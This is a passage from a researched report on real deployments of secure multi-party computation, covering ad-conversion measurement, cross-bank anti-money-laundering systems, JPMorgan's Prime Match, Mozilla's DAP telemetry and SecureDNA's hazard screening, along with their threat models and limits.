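In the shoe example, suppose Ben spent $40, Carla $25 and David $90. The shop attaches each amount to the customer's blinded entry, encrypted so that only the shop can read it. After finding the two matches, the website adds their encrypted amounts without decrypting them and sends the encrypted total to the shop. The shop decrypts it and gets $65.

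With so few customers, the shop could work out that only Ben and Carla's purchases add up to $65. The protocol therefore suits long lists, and the website can stop before computing the total if there are too few matches. Ion and colleagues also suggested leaving out unusually large purchases, rounding the amounts or adding random noise to the result. Even an accurate total doesn't show how much the advertisement earned, because some people who saw it would have bought the shoes anyway.

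Ion and colleagues gave only general reasons why businesses needed this. They wrote that each side strongly wanted to keep its data private, and that using a trusted third party or an isolated computer could be unacceptable. This account of the obstacle is plausible, but it comes from one side of the market and includes no evidence from advertisers. The regular use is more persuasive, with around 1,000 runs between each pair of businesses on a typical day and about 100,000 people on each list.

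### Cheap and simple enough to deploy

A run of this size took 74 seconds of computing and transferred 8 megabytes. At commercial cloud prices, 1,000 such runs cost 84 cents.

About three quarters of that cost was for sending data. Transferring a gigabyte between companies cost as much as eight hours of computing, so Ion and colleagues preferred a slower protocol that sent less data. With about a million people on each list, the best general-purpose alternative took two minutes instead of 13, but it transferred 30 times as much data and cost over 20 times as much. The businesses could wait longer because they needed the totals only for periodic reports.

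Ion and colleagues settled for semi-honest security, partly because stronger protection would have required sending more data. They also wanted a protocol they could explain to everyone who had to approve it, including people at other companies. Businesses are wary of new cryptography, and a simple design based on familiar methods is easier to program, check and maintain. Boston's designers had given similar reasons. Ion and colleagues relied on each side's incentives, contracts and code inspections to protect against cheating. They also pointed out that semi-honest security protects the data if someone later steals either business's records of a run.

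### Forged totals and padded lists

The website may have a reason to cheat, because the shop will probably buy more advertising if the total is high. Under semi-honest security, the website could ignore the matches, encrypt any number and send it to the shop as the total. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality* (Miao et al., 2020) presents a version with malicious security, which prevents this forgery.

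But the website could pad its list. If it falsely claimed that David had seen the advertisement, the total would rise from $65 to $155. Malicious security does not prevent this, because the protocol correctly processes a false list. The shop can compare the number of entries the website submits with the number of viewers it paid for, but the website could keep the number the same by replacing people unlikely to buy with likely customers. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare the list with the website's records of who saw the advertisement.

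Either side could also use false entries to spy on individuals. For example, the website could submit David's address among thousands of invented ones, and a single match would show that David is a customer.

The shop could learn even more by inventing amounts. Suppose it enters $1 for Ben, $2 for Carla and $4 for David. A total of $3 can only mean that Ben and Carla saw the advertisement and David did not. The shop could keep doubling the amounts and test about 32 people in one run, because the system allowed totals of up to 32 bits. It could fill the rest of its list with real customers at $0 each, so the website would find plenty of matches and have no reason to stop the run.

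Requiring the shop to remove large purchases would not prevent this, because a dishonest shop could leave them in. The website could protect its users by adding enough random noise to the encrypted total to hide the largest amount the shop could enter for one person. This would make the shop's total less accurate, but the error could be small with 100,000 people on each list and a sensible limit on each purchase.

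## Banks searching for fraud and matching trades together

Private set intersection works well when two parties compare two lists. Banks looking for money launderers have a harder task, because the pattern may run through several banks, each holding only a fragment of it. Most systems built for this are still trials, but JPMorgan's system for matching its clients' share trades went live in 2021.

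### Why one bank can't see the pattern

Criminals often hide the origin of money by moving it through a chain of accounts, which investigators call layering. Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill's *FinTracer* gives the example of fraud against Australia's disability insurance scheme. If a gang receives a payment from the scheme and sends it straight abroad, its bank could spot the combination. But if the money first passes through accounts at two other banks, the first bank knows that it came from the scheme and the last knows that it left the country, but no bank knows both.

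Banks can't freely share customer information with one another because they owe customers confidentiality and data protection law restricts what they may pass on. Rival banks also risk breaching competition law when they exchange information about customers or agree whom to refuse. In the Netherlands, van Egmond, Rooijakkers and Sangers wrote that sharing data between banks is often undesirable for privacy reasons or restricted by legislation.

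Many countries also make it a crime to tip off a suspect. An Australian bank must report suspicious customers to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, but telling another bank about the report is usually an offence. AUSTRAC can't see the whole chain either, because banks don't report domestic payments to it unless they already suspect something.

The Boston study published averages over dozens of employers, so MPC could hide everything that employers wanted to protect. The useful output of a search for money launderers is a suspicion about a particular customer, which the secrecy rules cover. MPC can hide the records that led to the suspicion, but whoever receives it still needs legal authority to do so.

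### Passing risk scores from bank to bank

The Dutch research institute TNO has worked with ABN AMRO and Rabobank on a method for tracing risk through payments. Each bank gives its accounts a risk score, based for example on how much of their income is cash. The method then raises the scores of accounts that receive money from risky accounts.

Suppose a car wash with a score of 80 pays €6,000 to a trading company, and a bakery with a score of 20 pays it €2,000. The trading company passes the €8,000 to a property company. In each round, the new score of an account that has received money is the average of its own score and its payers' scores, with the payers weighted by how much they sent.

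| Account | Bank | Starting score | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Bakery | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Trading company | 2 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Property company | 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The car wash sent three quarters of the money the trading company received, so the payers' weighted score is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. The average of 65 and the trading company's own score of 5 is 35. The property company's score doesn't change in the first round, because its only payer still had a low score when the round began. It rises to 20 in the second round.

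To keep the scores secret, the banks jointly create an encryption key, and none of them can decrypt alone. Bank 1 encrypts the car wash's 80 and sends it to bank 2. The encryption is homomorphic, so bank 2 can multiply the encrypted 80 by 0.75, add the bakery's contribution and average the result with the trading company's score. The result is an encrypted 35, which bank 2 can't read and sends to bank 3 for the next round. After the last round, the banks work together to decrypt each score for the bank that holds the account. The method takes fairly little computation because the receiving bank knows how much each payer sent, so no bank has to multiply two encrypted numbers.

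The results can still reveal another bank's scores. If the banks stopped after one round, bank 2 would see that the trading company's score had risen from 5 to 35. It knows every other number in the sum, so it could calculate the car wash's score of 80. More rounds would make this harder, and the banks could choose to decrypt only whether a score passes some threshold. But even then, a warning would tell bank 2 that one of its customer's payers probably looked suspicious to another bank, as would the same warning from a trusted accountant.

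ABN AMRO reported good early results on an artificial dataset of fictional clients. A larger study, *Privacy-preserving anti-money laundering using secure multi-party computation* (van Egmond et al., 2024), used real data from a large Dutch bank to test whether passing scores along helps. With the system set to catch a fifth of the unusual accounts, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 15% to 40%, so investigators would examine 50 accounts instead of 133 to find 20 unusual ones. This is a substantial gain, but the test used unencrypted data from a single bank, so it doesn't show how much the other banks' data would add.

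The encrypted version ran between three simulated banks on one ordinary server. Two rounds over 200,000 transactions took just under three hours, and the time grew in proportion to the number of accounts and transactions. Australians make about 268 million bank payments a month, which at that rate would take the same server more than five months to process, though more machines would shorten this considerably.

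### Australia's search for chains of payments

FinTracer, the system from Brand and his co-authors at AUSTRAC, reached national scale by computing something simpler than an account's risk. It checks whether money could have reached the account from a given type of source in a limited number of steps.

An AUSTRAC analyst describes the source accounts, such as those that receive disability payments, and the destination accounts, such as those that send large sums abroad. The analyst also specifies which transfers to follow, such as those totalling at least $10,000 since a certain date between accounts with no earlier dealings. Each bank applies these descriptions to its own records, so the analyst doesn't need to know which accounts exist.

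Each bank then attaches a 1 to each of its source accounts, encrypted so that only AUSTRAC can decrypt it. In every round, the banks pass the encrypted numbers along the chosen transfers, and the receiving bank adds up the numbers that arrive at each account. If a disability payment moves from bank 1 to bank 2 and then to bank 3, the encrypted 1 reaches bank 3 after two rounds. An account that receives nothing from a source stays at zero.

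At the end, each bank multiplies the numbers for its destination accounts by random numbers, which leaves zeros unchanged and makes the others meaningless. The bank shuffles the list before AUSTRAC decrypts it, so AUSTRAC learns which accounts match but nothing about those that don't. The designers also let each bank learn which of its own accounts matched, because the banks took part voluntarily and wanted to know about their own risks.

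Brand and colleagues measured the system's speed on random networks of up to about 134 million accounts and 268 million payments, with one cloud machine for each of Australia's four major banks. A round took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor per bank and required sending 32 gigabytes, which compression could have cut to a quarter of that. The speed comes partly from a fast form of encryption and partly from tracking only a yes-or-no value for each account.

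They also tested FinTracer on real Australian transaction data to check that it could find actual crimes. Some of this work was classified, and they published no figures for how many crimes FinTracer found or missed. Their account describes tests rather than routine use.

FinTracer relies heavily on AUSTRAC's honesty. If the agency colluded with one bank, the two could learn something about payments at the others. The designers accepted this because AUSTRAC is a government agency that regulates the banks. The system also can't stop a bank from lying about its accounts. AUSTRAC then investigates every match in readable form, so it would probably discover an invented one, but it would have no reason to look for an account that a bank had left out.

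Brand and colleagues argued that FinTracer exchanges no more information than Australian law already allows, because AUSTRAC learns only about accounts that have become suspicious. This makes it the best example here of cryptography designed to fit an existing authority. Some people would object that the query searches the payments of millions who are suspected of nothing, even if nobody reads those payments. The designers' definition of privacy covers only what each party learns, so it doesn't address this objection.

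*fintracer and friends* (2023), by a former AUSTRAC colleague of Brand's, reports that commercial products are already available for the simpler task of finding matching entries in two institutions' records. One such method, Ma3tch, runs in FIU.net, a European system.

### Trials on invented payments

International organisations have tested other ways to combine banks' data, mostly on artificial payments.

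| Project | Technique | Data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch score passing | MPC built on homomorphic encryption | Real for one bank; simulated banks for the encrypted runs | Research |
| FinTracer | Homomorphic encryption | Real for detection; artificial for timing | Tested by AUSTRAC |
| Aurora | Machine learning with several privacy technologies | Artificial | Second phase under way in 2025 |
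| Hertha | Machine learning on a payment system's own records | Artificial | Completed in 2025 |
| Swift's trials | Federated learning, enclaves and other privacy technologies | Artificial | Trial; real data to follow |

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran the first phase of Aurora until 2023. Its researchers simulated payments among more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries and included money laundering schemes in the data. According to BIS's *Project Aurora*, joint analysis detected up to three times as much laundering as current methods and reduced false alarms by up to 80%.

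These figures probably overstate the value of cooperation. They come from comparing joint analysis that used machine learning with banks that worked alone and used fixed rules. A bank could switch to machine learning without sharing anything, so some of the improvement may not come from the other banks' data. BIS concluded that real-world trials were essential. In July 2025 it was still asking banks, companies and researchers for case studies, and planned a series of trials that might lead to a pilot.

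In Hertha, the BIS and the Bank of England tested how much the operator of a payment system could detect from the payments it already sees. The operator sees payments between all the banks that use the system but knows little about the people behind them. The test used 308 million artificial transactions among 1.8 million accounts. With the operator's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, and the improvement was 26% for criminal patterns they had not seen before. These gains are far smaller than Aurora's, but the method doesn't require banks to pool anything.

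Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has tried using federated learning to detect fraud. Each bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own payments and sends only the changes to the model's settings to a coordinator, which combines them. Customers' records stay at the bank, but the changes can reveal something about those records, so Swift added secure enclaves, which its partner Google Cloud calls confidential computing.

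Swift reported that, on ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained at one institution. This comparison is fairer than Aurora's because both sides used machine learning. In another trial, banks used privacy technologies to check intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time, which could let them stop a payment before it is sent. TechIntelPro, a trade publication, reported that the next phase would use real transactions.

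Artificial data makes such tests legal and repeatable, but it also makes them easier, because the researchers created the criminal payments and know which ones they are. Banks seldom find out whether a customer they reported was laundering money, so their examples for training a model or judging its results are much less reliable.

### What the law allowed without cryptography

Singapore dealt with the legal obstacle by passing a law in 2023 that lets banks warn one another about suspicious customers. In April 2024 the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a platform called COSMIC for this purpose with six major banks. A bank whose customer shows enough specified warning signs can ask another bank for information or send it an alert. The law protects banks from breach-of-confidence claims if they share information under its conditions. At first, COSMIC covered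 only the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

The banks exchange this information in readable form. *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) cites COSMIC as an example of a trusted third party and says that many institutions still lack a lawful way to share data securely. Australia also has a conventional partnership, the Fintel Alliance, which has brought together banks, police and government agencies since 2017. AUSTRAC has announced that it is expanding the alliance after law enforcement successes.

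In 2020 five Dutch banks, including ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up a more ambitious project, Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), to look for suspicious patterns in their combined payments. They replaced names and account numbers with codes before sending the data, but did not use MPC. TMNL began with business customers, and the banks needed a new law to monitor payments together on a larger scale. The government proposed one, but the Dutch data protection authority attacked it as mass surveillance.

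The EU then adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that undercut the plan. Article 75, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to form partnerships and exchange information about customers, including their transactions. But it largely limits this to customers already associated with higher risk, or whose risk a bank needs more information to determine. TMNL instead screened everyone's payments to discover who was risky. In 2024 the banks decided to wind it down, citing the new regulation.

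The banks in TMNL had found a way to combine their data without MPC. TMNL stopped because they lacked lasting permission to use that method, not because its technology had failed.

MPC could help a partnership meet the conditions in Article 75. Banks must assess the effect on data protection before they start, and must take security measures that suit the information they exchange. The assessment is easier to pass if no participant can read the others' records. It is less clear that MPC could bring back TMNL's type of screening, because passing scores along a chain requires banks to include the ordinary accounts in the middle. Banks would need to show that sharing an encrypted score for a low-risk customer doesn't count as exchanging information about that customer. The secret-shared records in Estonia raise the same unsettled legal question.

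The new legal routes, COSMIC and Article 75, let a bank pass on or follow up a suspicion that somebody already has. They can miss layering, which works because each bank on its own may see nothing suspicious. Score passing and FinTracer could find these cases. A legislature would have to decide whether catching them justifies searching everyone's payments, and encryption affects only part of that decision.

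### Comparing indebted farms

A Danish prototype from 2015 had a less sensitive output. Many Danish farmers were deep in debt, and small banks wanted to know which ran their farms well enough to repay a new loan. A bank with few farming customers had little to compare them with. A consultancy held the accounts of thousands of farms but had to keep them confidential, and the banks could not reveal who their customers were. Removing a customer's name would not have helped much, because the consultancy could probably have recognised the farm from its figures.

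The prototype compared each farm with the best performers that used similar amounts of labour, land and capital. A customer's farm that produced 4 million kroner's worth of goods scored 80% if the best performers would have produced 5 million from the same resources. Scores varied widely among farms with similar levels of debt, so they gave banks information that a debt ratio could not.

Two servers calculated the scores with malicious security. Each score came with a tag that let the bank detect any alteration, similar to the tags MPC servers use to check one another's values.

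The developers reported answers in about 25 seconds from a database of about 2,500 farms, but the secure computation itself used fewer farms. Only the best farms affect the comparison, and the consultancy could pick them out beforehand on its own computers. In the largest category, this reduced the number of crop farms from 2,645 to 63.

The time also excluded the preparation of random material, which the prototype skipped by reusing the same material. The developers acknowledged that this is insecure and estimated that proper preparation would take about two minutes for each step of the calculation, or 20 minutes for a ten-step calculation. Covert security, with a one in five chance that a cheating server would escape detection, would have cut this to about 20 seconds a step.

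Selected banks tested the prototype while the developers' own organisations controlled both servers. The developers expected the consultancy and the Danish Bankers Association to run one server each in a commercial version. The case shows that malicious security was practical for a small financial calculation, but not that banks would pay for the answers.

### Why JPMorgan's system went live

Investment funds often want to buy or sell so many shares that the news alone would move the price against them. If a bank knows that one client wants to buy and another wants to sell, it can arrange the trade privately, so that neither client gets a worse price because the news got out. JPMorgan used to look for such matches by sending clients a list of shares it wanted to trade. The list partly reflected what other clients had recently bought and sold through the bank, so it gave clues about those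 clients' plans.

Clients asked the bank to leave their trades out. The bank also grouped shares or understated quantities, which made matches harder to find. According to a J.P. Morgan presentation, clients did not send the bank their own lists.

Customers of private trading venues had reason to be careful. *SoK: Privacy-Preserving Order Matching* (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026) cites several American cases in which operators misused customers' orders. At one firm, ITG, a secret trading desk used live feeds of those orders. In 2018 the US securities regulator responded by requiring operators to disclose their safeguards, but customers still have to trust the operators to follow them.

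*Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that JPMorgan has run since September 2021. Twice an hour, clients can upload a list of shares with the smallest and largest quantity of each they would trade. The client's browser encrypts the list before sending it. If one fund wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 200, the system proposes a trade of 100, the smaller number. If there is no match, neither the bank nor the other client learns what a fund wanted.

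The bank can tell which of two clients' quantities is smaller without seeing either. Each client splits the binary digits of its quantity into random pieces, which the two clients divide between them. Both then do the same sequence of additions on their pieces, mask the results with random numbers that only the two of them know, and shuffle them. The bank combines the two sets of results. The combined results contain a zero only if the first quantity is no larger than the second. The clients never have to multiply hidden numbers, which keeps the number of messages low.

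The protocol protects against clients who cheat, but assumes that the bank follows the rules. Polychroniadou and colleagues argued that clients generally trust JPMorgan, which is heavily regulated and would not risk its reputation. Clients who trust the bank not to sabotage the protocol may still want their orders hidden, because an employee who could read an order might use or leak it. The bank also supplies the browser program, so clients depend on its honesty much as Chrome users depend on Google's.

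Prime Match avoided several of the difficulties that hold back the search for money launderers. JPMorgan could launch it without asking other institutions to run servers. Clients needed only a browser, which the designers thought helped it succeed because clients would not commit technical staff to an untested product. Both sides gain financially from a match. The system takes about 22 minutes to compare two clients' lists of 5,000 shares with the bank's. That would be too slow for private high-speed trading venues, but the old exchange of lists had also taken minutes.

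Most importantly, the output is a trade that both clients have asked for. Neither minds the other learning about it, so no secrecy rule prevents the disclosure. False orders are also less of a problem than false risk scores, because a client who enters one to probe the market may end up with shares it did not want.

There is fairly good evidence that the need for secrecy had blocked this cooperation, because clients had already refused to share their lists under the bank's ordinary assurances. It is harder to judge how much the cryptography changed, because all the evidence comes from JPMorgan's own staff and their collaborators, who gave no figures for how many more trades the system produced or how many clients began to submit lists.

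### Secrecy, permission and the quality of the data

JPMorgan's obstacle was commercial secrecy, a problem that cryptography could solve. For cross-bank searches, the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of legal authority. COSMIC began once Singapore changed its law, even though participants can read the information they share. TMNL had the data and the support of five banks, but closed when the law changed to restrict its work. FinTracer could avoid the problem only because AUSTRAC already had the legal power to receive banks' suspicions.

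MPC can still strengthen the case for legal permission, though it can't replace that permission. Lawmakers may be more willing to permit a search that hides innocent customers' records than one that pools them, and Article 75 calls for safeguards of this kind.

Poor data may turn out to be the next obstacle. Two banks usually both record a payment between them, so their records can be checked against each other, but a risk score has no second record. If one bank gives a cash-heavy shop 80 and another would give the same shop 30, the scores that reach the end of the chain depend on which bank the money started at. A bank might also give a profitable customer too low a risk score, and the encrypted calculation would pass it along without revealing the error. After Aurora's first phase, BIS listed common data standards among the topics that needed further experiments. Artificial data can't show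 how serious these problems are, because its creators choose how well the banks' records and scores agree.

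## Firefox usage statistics split between two organisations

In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, announced that it would use MPC to gather statistics that its own privacy rules had prevented it from collecting. The input parties are its users' browsers. There can be millions of them, and Mozilla doesn't know who controls them, so the system has to handle some that send false data.

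### What Mozilla could not measure

Mozilla's *Data Collection*, a set of rules for its engineers, starts from the principle that even Mozilla shouldn't be able to learn which sites a user visits or what they do there. With a few listed exceptions, anyone should be able to confirm from Firefox's source code that it never reveals this information, rather than having to trust a promise from Mozilla not to look. Firefox does send Mozilla ordinary usage data, such as how much memory it uses, along with a code for each browser. Someone might be able to link that code to a person, so Mozilla generally limits this data to facts of low sensitivity.

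The rule made some faults hard to find. Firefox reported how long pages took to load, but not which pages. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains that websites constantly change their code, which sometimes triggers a fault in the browser. The average load time across the whole web barely changes when one site slows down. If Mozilla knew which site had become much slower overnight, it could probably find the cause and fix it.

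Mozilla wanted a particular measurement and went without it, which is good evidence that the obstacle was real, although the account comes from the announcement of the new system. But Mozilla had created the obstacle itself and could decide alone whether MPC satisfied the rule, whereas the Estonian researchers had to persuade a regulator and a tax board.

Mozilla could also have asked for volunteers, since its rules allow it to collect browsing data from people who specifically agree, though their computers and habits might not have been typical. Another option was randomised response, which Apple and Google have used, in which each device sometimes gives a false answer on purpose. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose 1% of a million phones have a sensitive app and each phone reverses its answer 49% of the time. About 490,200 phones will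 report having the app, compared with 490,000 if none had it. Chance alone moves the count by about 500, so the phone maker would wrongly conclude about a third of the time that nobody has the app. Reversing fewer answers gives a better estimate but reveals more about each phone.

A third option was Oblivious HTTP, which Mozilla adopted at the same time. An outside company, Fastly, can see who sent each message but can't read it, and passes it to Mozilla without identifying the sender. Mozilla can then read the message, which MPC would prevent. This might have been enough to collect loading times for a fixed list of popular sites. It is riskier when the contents could identify someone, as the address of a private page might, so Mozilla requires a privacy expert to analyse every use.

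### How two servers count visits

Mozilla uses the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which splits each browser's report between two servers. Mozilla runs one, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit best known for providing free website security certificates through Let's Encrypt, runs the other.

Suppose Mozilla wants to know how many people visited a page that has a known fault. Anna and Carla visited it, so their browsers record 1, while Ben's records 0. Each browser splits its number into two shares, as with the salaries earlier, and sends one to Mozilla's server and the other to ISRG's. Each server adds up its shares, and Mozilla combines the two totals, as described in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023). Here it gets 2. Mozilla is therefore both a computing party and the result party, and would need only the shares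 on ISRG's server to reconstruct the individual reports.

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining steps. The browser encrypts each share for a different server but sends both to one of them, the Leader. The Leader passes on the other server's share, which it can't read or change. According to Mozilla's published code, Firefox takes both servers' encryption keys from its own settings. This avoids a weakness of the Boston study, where the university supplied the Council's key and could have replaced it with its own.

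The servers release a total only when they have a minimum number of reports, and they release it only once, so nobody can isolate a late report by subtracting one total from another. They also add random noise. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding noise to the total reduces accuracy much less than having every browser add its own, as in randomised response.

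Individual reports stay hidden as long as one of the two servers is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are, because a dishonest server could change it by any amount. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accepted this because protecting against lying servers would have weakened privacy and slowed the system. There are only a few servers and everyone knows who runs them, so the other participants may be able to remove a faulty one. For Firefox this choice seems reasonable, since Mozilla would gain nothing by falsifying statistics it collects for its own use.

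### Proving that a hidden number is 0 or 1

If Ben's browser entered 50 instead of 0, the total would be 52. Neither server could tell, because a share of 50 looks as random as a share of 0. To prevent this, each browser attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its number is 0 or 1. The technique comes from Prio, a system that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed.

Only 0 and 1 are equal to their own squares, so the browser has to prove that its number x satisfies x² = x. In slightly simplified form, Anna's browser picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3. It uses them to define two straight lines, f and g, which start at 5 and 3 when t = 0 and both reach x when t = 1. Since Anna's x is 1, the lines and their product are

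f(t) = 5 − 4t

g(t) = 3 − 2t

h(t) = f(t)·g(t) = 15 − 22t + 8t².

At t = 1 both lines equal x, so h(1) is x². The browser splits the two random numbers and the three coefficients of h between the servers, just as it split x.

The servers then check that h(1) equals x, and here both are 1. They also check that h is the product of f and g by testing it at a point the browser could not predict, such as t = 10. There f is −35, g is −17 and h is their product, 595. Each server calculates its shares of these values alone, and the two then combine them. The values don't reveal x, because the random starting numbers mask it.

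A browser that enters 50 fails because the true product gives h(1) = 2,500 instead of 50. The browser could submit a different curve that passes through 50, but that curve would match the true product at two points at most. Real systems have so many possible test points that the servers would almost certainly pick a point where the two differ. The servers derive the point from a secret key, and Geoghegan and colleagues warned that a browser that knew this key could forge a proof.

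A browser that sends false data can therefore change the count by no more than one. It can still report a visit that never happened, because the proof checks only that the number has the allowed form, not that it is true.

The same idea works for other statistics. To report a larger number, a browser can supply the number's binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1. To report which of ten options a user chose, it proves that nine hidden numbers are 0 and one is 1. But a wider range lets a false report distort the result more. If a browser can report any loading time up to 60 seconds, one false report of 60 among 100 honest reports of 2 raises the average to about 2.6 seconds. Counting how many pages took longer than ten seconds would limit the error from each false report to one page.

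Such proofs were once too slow for this purpose. In tests with five servers around the world, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh found that Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection, while a system that used conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower.

### Fake browsers

Someone who sets up 10,000 fake browsers can add 10,000 to the count, and every report will carry a valid proof. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It can also threaten privacy. If the minimum is 100 reports and an attacker supplies 99 of them, they can subtract those from the total to recover the one genuine report. The operator of the Leader is especially well placed to do this, because under some settings it chooses which reports to count together.

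Geoghegan and colleagues suggested several defences. The servers can accept reports only from users or devices with a confirmed identity and limit how many each may send. A relay can remove internet addresses, so that an attacker can't pick out one person's report. Noise protects a person even if the attacker knows every other report in the total.

Firefox can't easily use the first defence because people don't need an account to browse. Mozilla has written a module that limits how many DAP reports each browser sends, but an attacker can run a modified browser without it. The noise that hides Anna's visit doesn't correct a count that is 10,000 too high, so the system protects users' privacy better than the accuracy of the statistics.

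This is probably acceptable, since few people would profit from distorting Mozilla's list of faulty pages. It would be a bigger problem where people could gain from false reports. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh gave the example of a developer who exaggerates an app's popularity to get it onto the front page of an app store.

### Finding someone to run the other server

In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (2026), ISRG engineers Jones and Geoghegan named three practical barriers that had kept MPC out of this kind of work. One was speed. General-purpose MPC was far too slow for billions of reports, so DAP computes only a few kinds of statistic, and a browser can prepare a report in less than a millisecond.

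This speed comes with limits on what Mozilla can ask. Firefox's code supports only sums, lists of sums and histograms, so Mozilla has to decide in advance which sites to count and can't discover a faulty site it didn't include. Pitman wrote in 2023 that ISRG would soon test another method, Poplar, that can find commonly reported web addresses. Poplar counts how many hidden addresses share each possible beginning, keeps the common beginnings and extends them step by step. But by default, the current version of DAP lets the servers count each report only once, which rules out the repeated counts Poplar needs.

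Another barrier was that earlier projects usually needed a cryptographer to design and check each new computation. DAP provides ready-made designs for common statistics, but Jones and Geoghegan acknowledged that users still need specialists to plan the measurements and decide how much noise to add.

They thought the remaining barrier, finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server, was the hardest and had stopped most would-be deployments. The Boston team had met the same problem when the Women's Workforce Council lacked the skills to run a server. ISRG's answer is Divvi Up, a service in which ISRG runs one server and the customer runs the other. DAP also gives most of the work to the Leader, so the second organisation has less to do.

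Unlike Danisco and the growers' association in the Danish auction, Mozilla and ISRG don't have opposing interests. Mozilla relies mainly on reputation, arguing that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat. That is plausible, since Let's Encrypt also depends on public trust. ISRG also has other supporters. According to its *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*, those two organisations paid for some of the development. But ISRG provides the service to Mozilla, and Jones used to lead Mozilla's cryptography engineering team. These ties make the two organisations less separate than rivals would be, though they don't suggest that anyone has cheated.

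Jones and Geoghegan described the privacy guarantees as "publicly verifiable", which is only partly true. Anyone can check in Firefox's source code that the browser splits its reports and encrypts the shares for two servers, but outsiders can't check that Mozilla and ISRG never combine the shares. The two organisations could even expose the reports by accident if both stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, which could then recombine them.

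### Billions of reports and an unfinished standard

Mozilla experimented with Prio in Firefox around 2018, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-ppm-01* (2025). The first large use came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted to know how well exposure-notification apps were working. These apps warned people that they had been near someone infected. ISRG began building a service based on Prio in the summer of 2020 and had it running by the end of the year. The service had processed over 12 billion measurements by the time ISRG renamed the project Divvi Up.

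According to Jones and Geoghegan, the present service had handled over 4.5 billion reports by July 2026, with peaks above 450 million a week. The average over a little more than three years was roughly 28 million a week, and a single peak week can account for about a tenth of the total. They explained that one experiment can produce a burst far above the normal level.

These figures come from the operator and cover all of Divvi Up's customers. They count reports, not people, and one browser can send many reports. They are strong evidence that MPC can run continuously on ordinary cloud servers at a scale far beyond the Danish, Boston and Estonian projects. They are weaker evidence of its value to Mozilla, because Jones and Geoghegan did not describe any fault that Mozilla had found or fixed with the results. In a talk the month before, *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed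 Aggregation Protocol* (2026), they acknowledged that practical deployments of MPC "remain rare".

DAP is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had aimed to send it for final approval in December 2023. The twentieth draft appeared in October 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but its editors still have to revise the text and wait for a companion document on the cryptography. That document, by Barnes and colleagues, was still a draft in August 2026, though the research group responsible for it supports it.

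The delay causes practical problems because new drafts often break compatibility with old ones. Firefox's published code uploads reports with a type of web request that DAP replaced in its tenth draft, so the browser appears to follow an earlier draft. A stable standard would make it easier for other organisations to run compatible servers, which ISRG hopes they will do. Until then, a company that wants a second operator has few alternatives to ISRG.

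## Screening DNA orders against a secret list of hazards

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Nearly all of it is used for ordinary research and medicine, but someone could also try to order the genes of a dangerous virus. Many companies compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences before making the DNA. SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, does this with MPC. Andrew Yao, who posed the original MPC problem, helped conceive the service. Of the deployed uses of MPC, SecureDNA is the closest to AI verification, because the few customers it aims to catch have a strong reason to deceive it.

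The system keeps both customers' designs and the list of hazards secret. The designs can be valuable, so customers may not want an outside screening service to read them. The list is sensitive because, according to the project's page at the MIT Media Lab, a public list can't block a newly discovered threat without also pointing attackers to it.

MPC can hide a DNA order only from the screening service, because the company making the DNA has to read the order. The exception is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company needs to see the design. Every hazard on the screening list was already public in the version that Baum, Berlips and colleagues described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). They hoped to add unpublished threats once outside experts had tested the system's security.

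### From an order to an answer

The company's software first cuts the order into short overlapping windows. With windows of four letters, GATTACA would become GATT, ATTA, TTAC and TACA. The real windows have at least 30 letters, and the software also checks the protein fragments they would produce. To build its list, SecureDNA cuts known hazards into the same kind of windows, adds variants that it predicts would work the same way, and removes windows that also occur in harmless organisms. Screening then only has to find exact matches, which cryptographic methods can do with little computation.

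The software blinds each window's hash by raising it to a secret power, as Google's password check does. But Google held both the stolen passwords and the key that protected them. If one organisation held both the list and the key here, it could guess likely windows, hash them and compare the results with customers' orders. SecureDNA therefore keeps the list in a database that doesn't hold the key, and splits the key among several keyservers.

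Suppose the key is 5 and three keyservers hold the numbers 9, 13 and 17. These lie on a straight line that starts at 5 and rises by 4 with each server, so any two of them determine the key. Servers 1 and 2 could calculate it as 2 × 9 − 13 = 5, but they can apply the key together without ever doing so.

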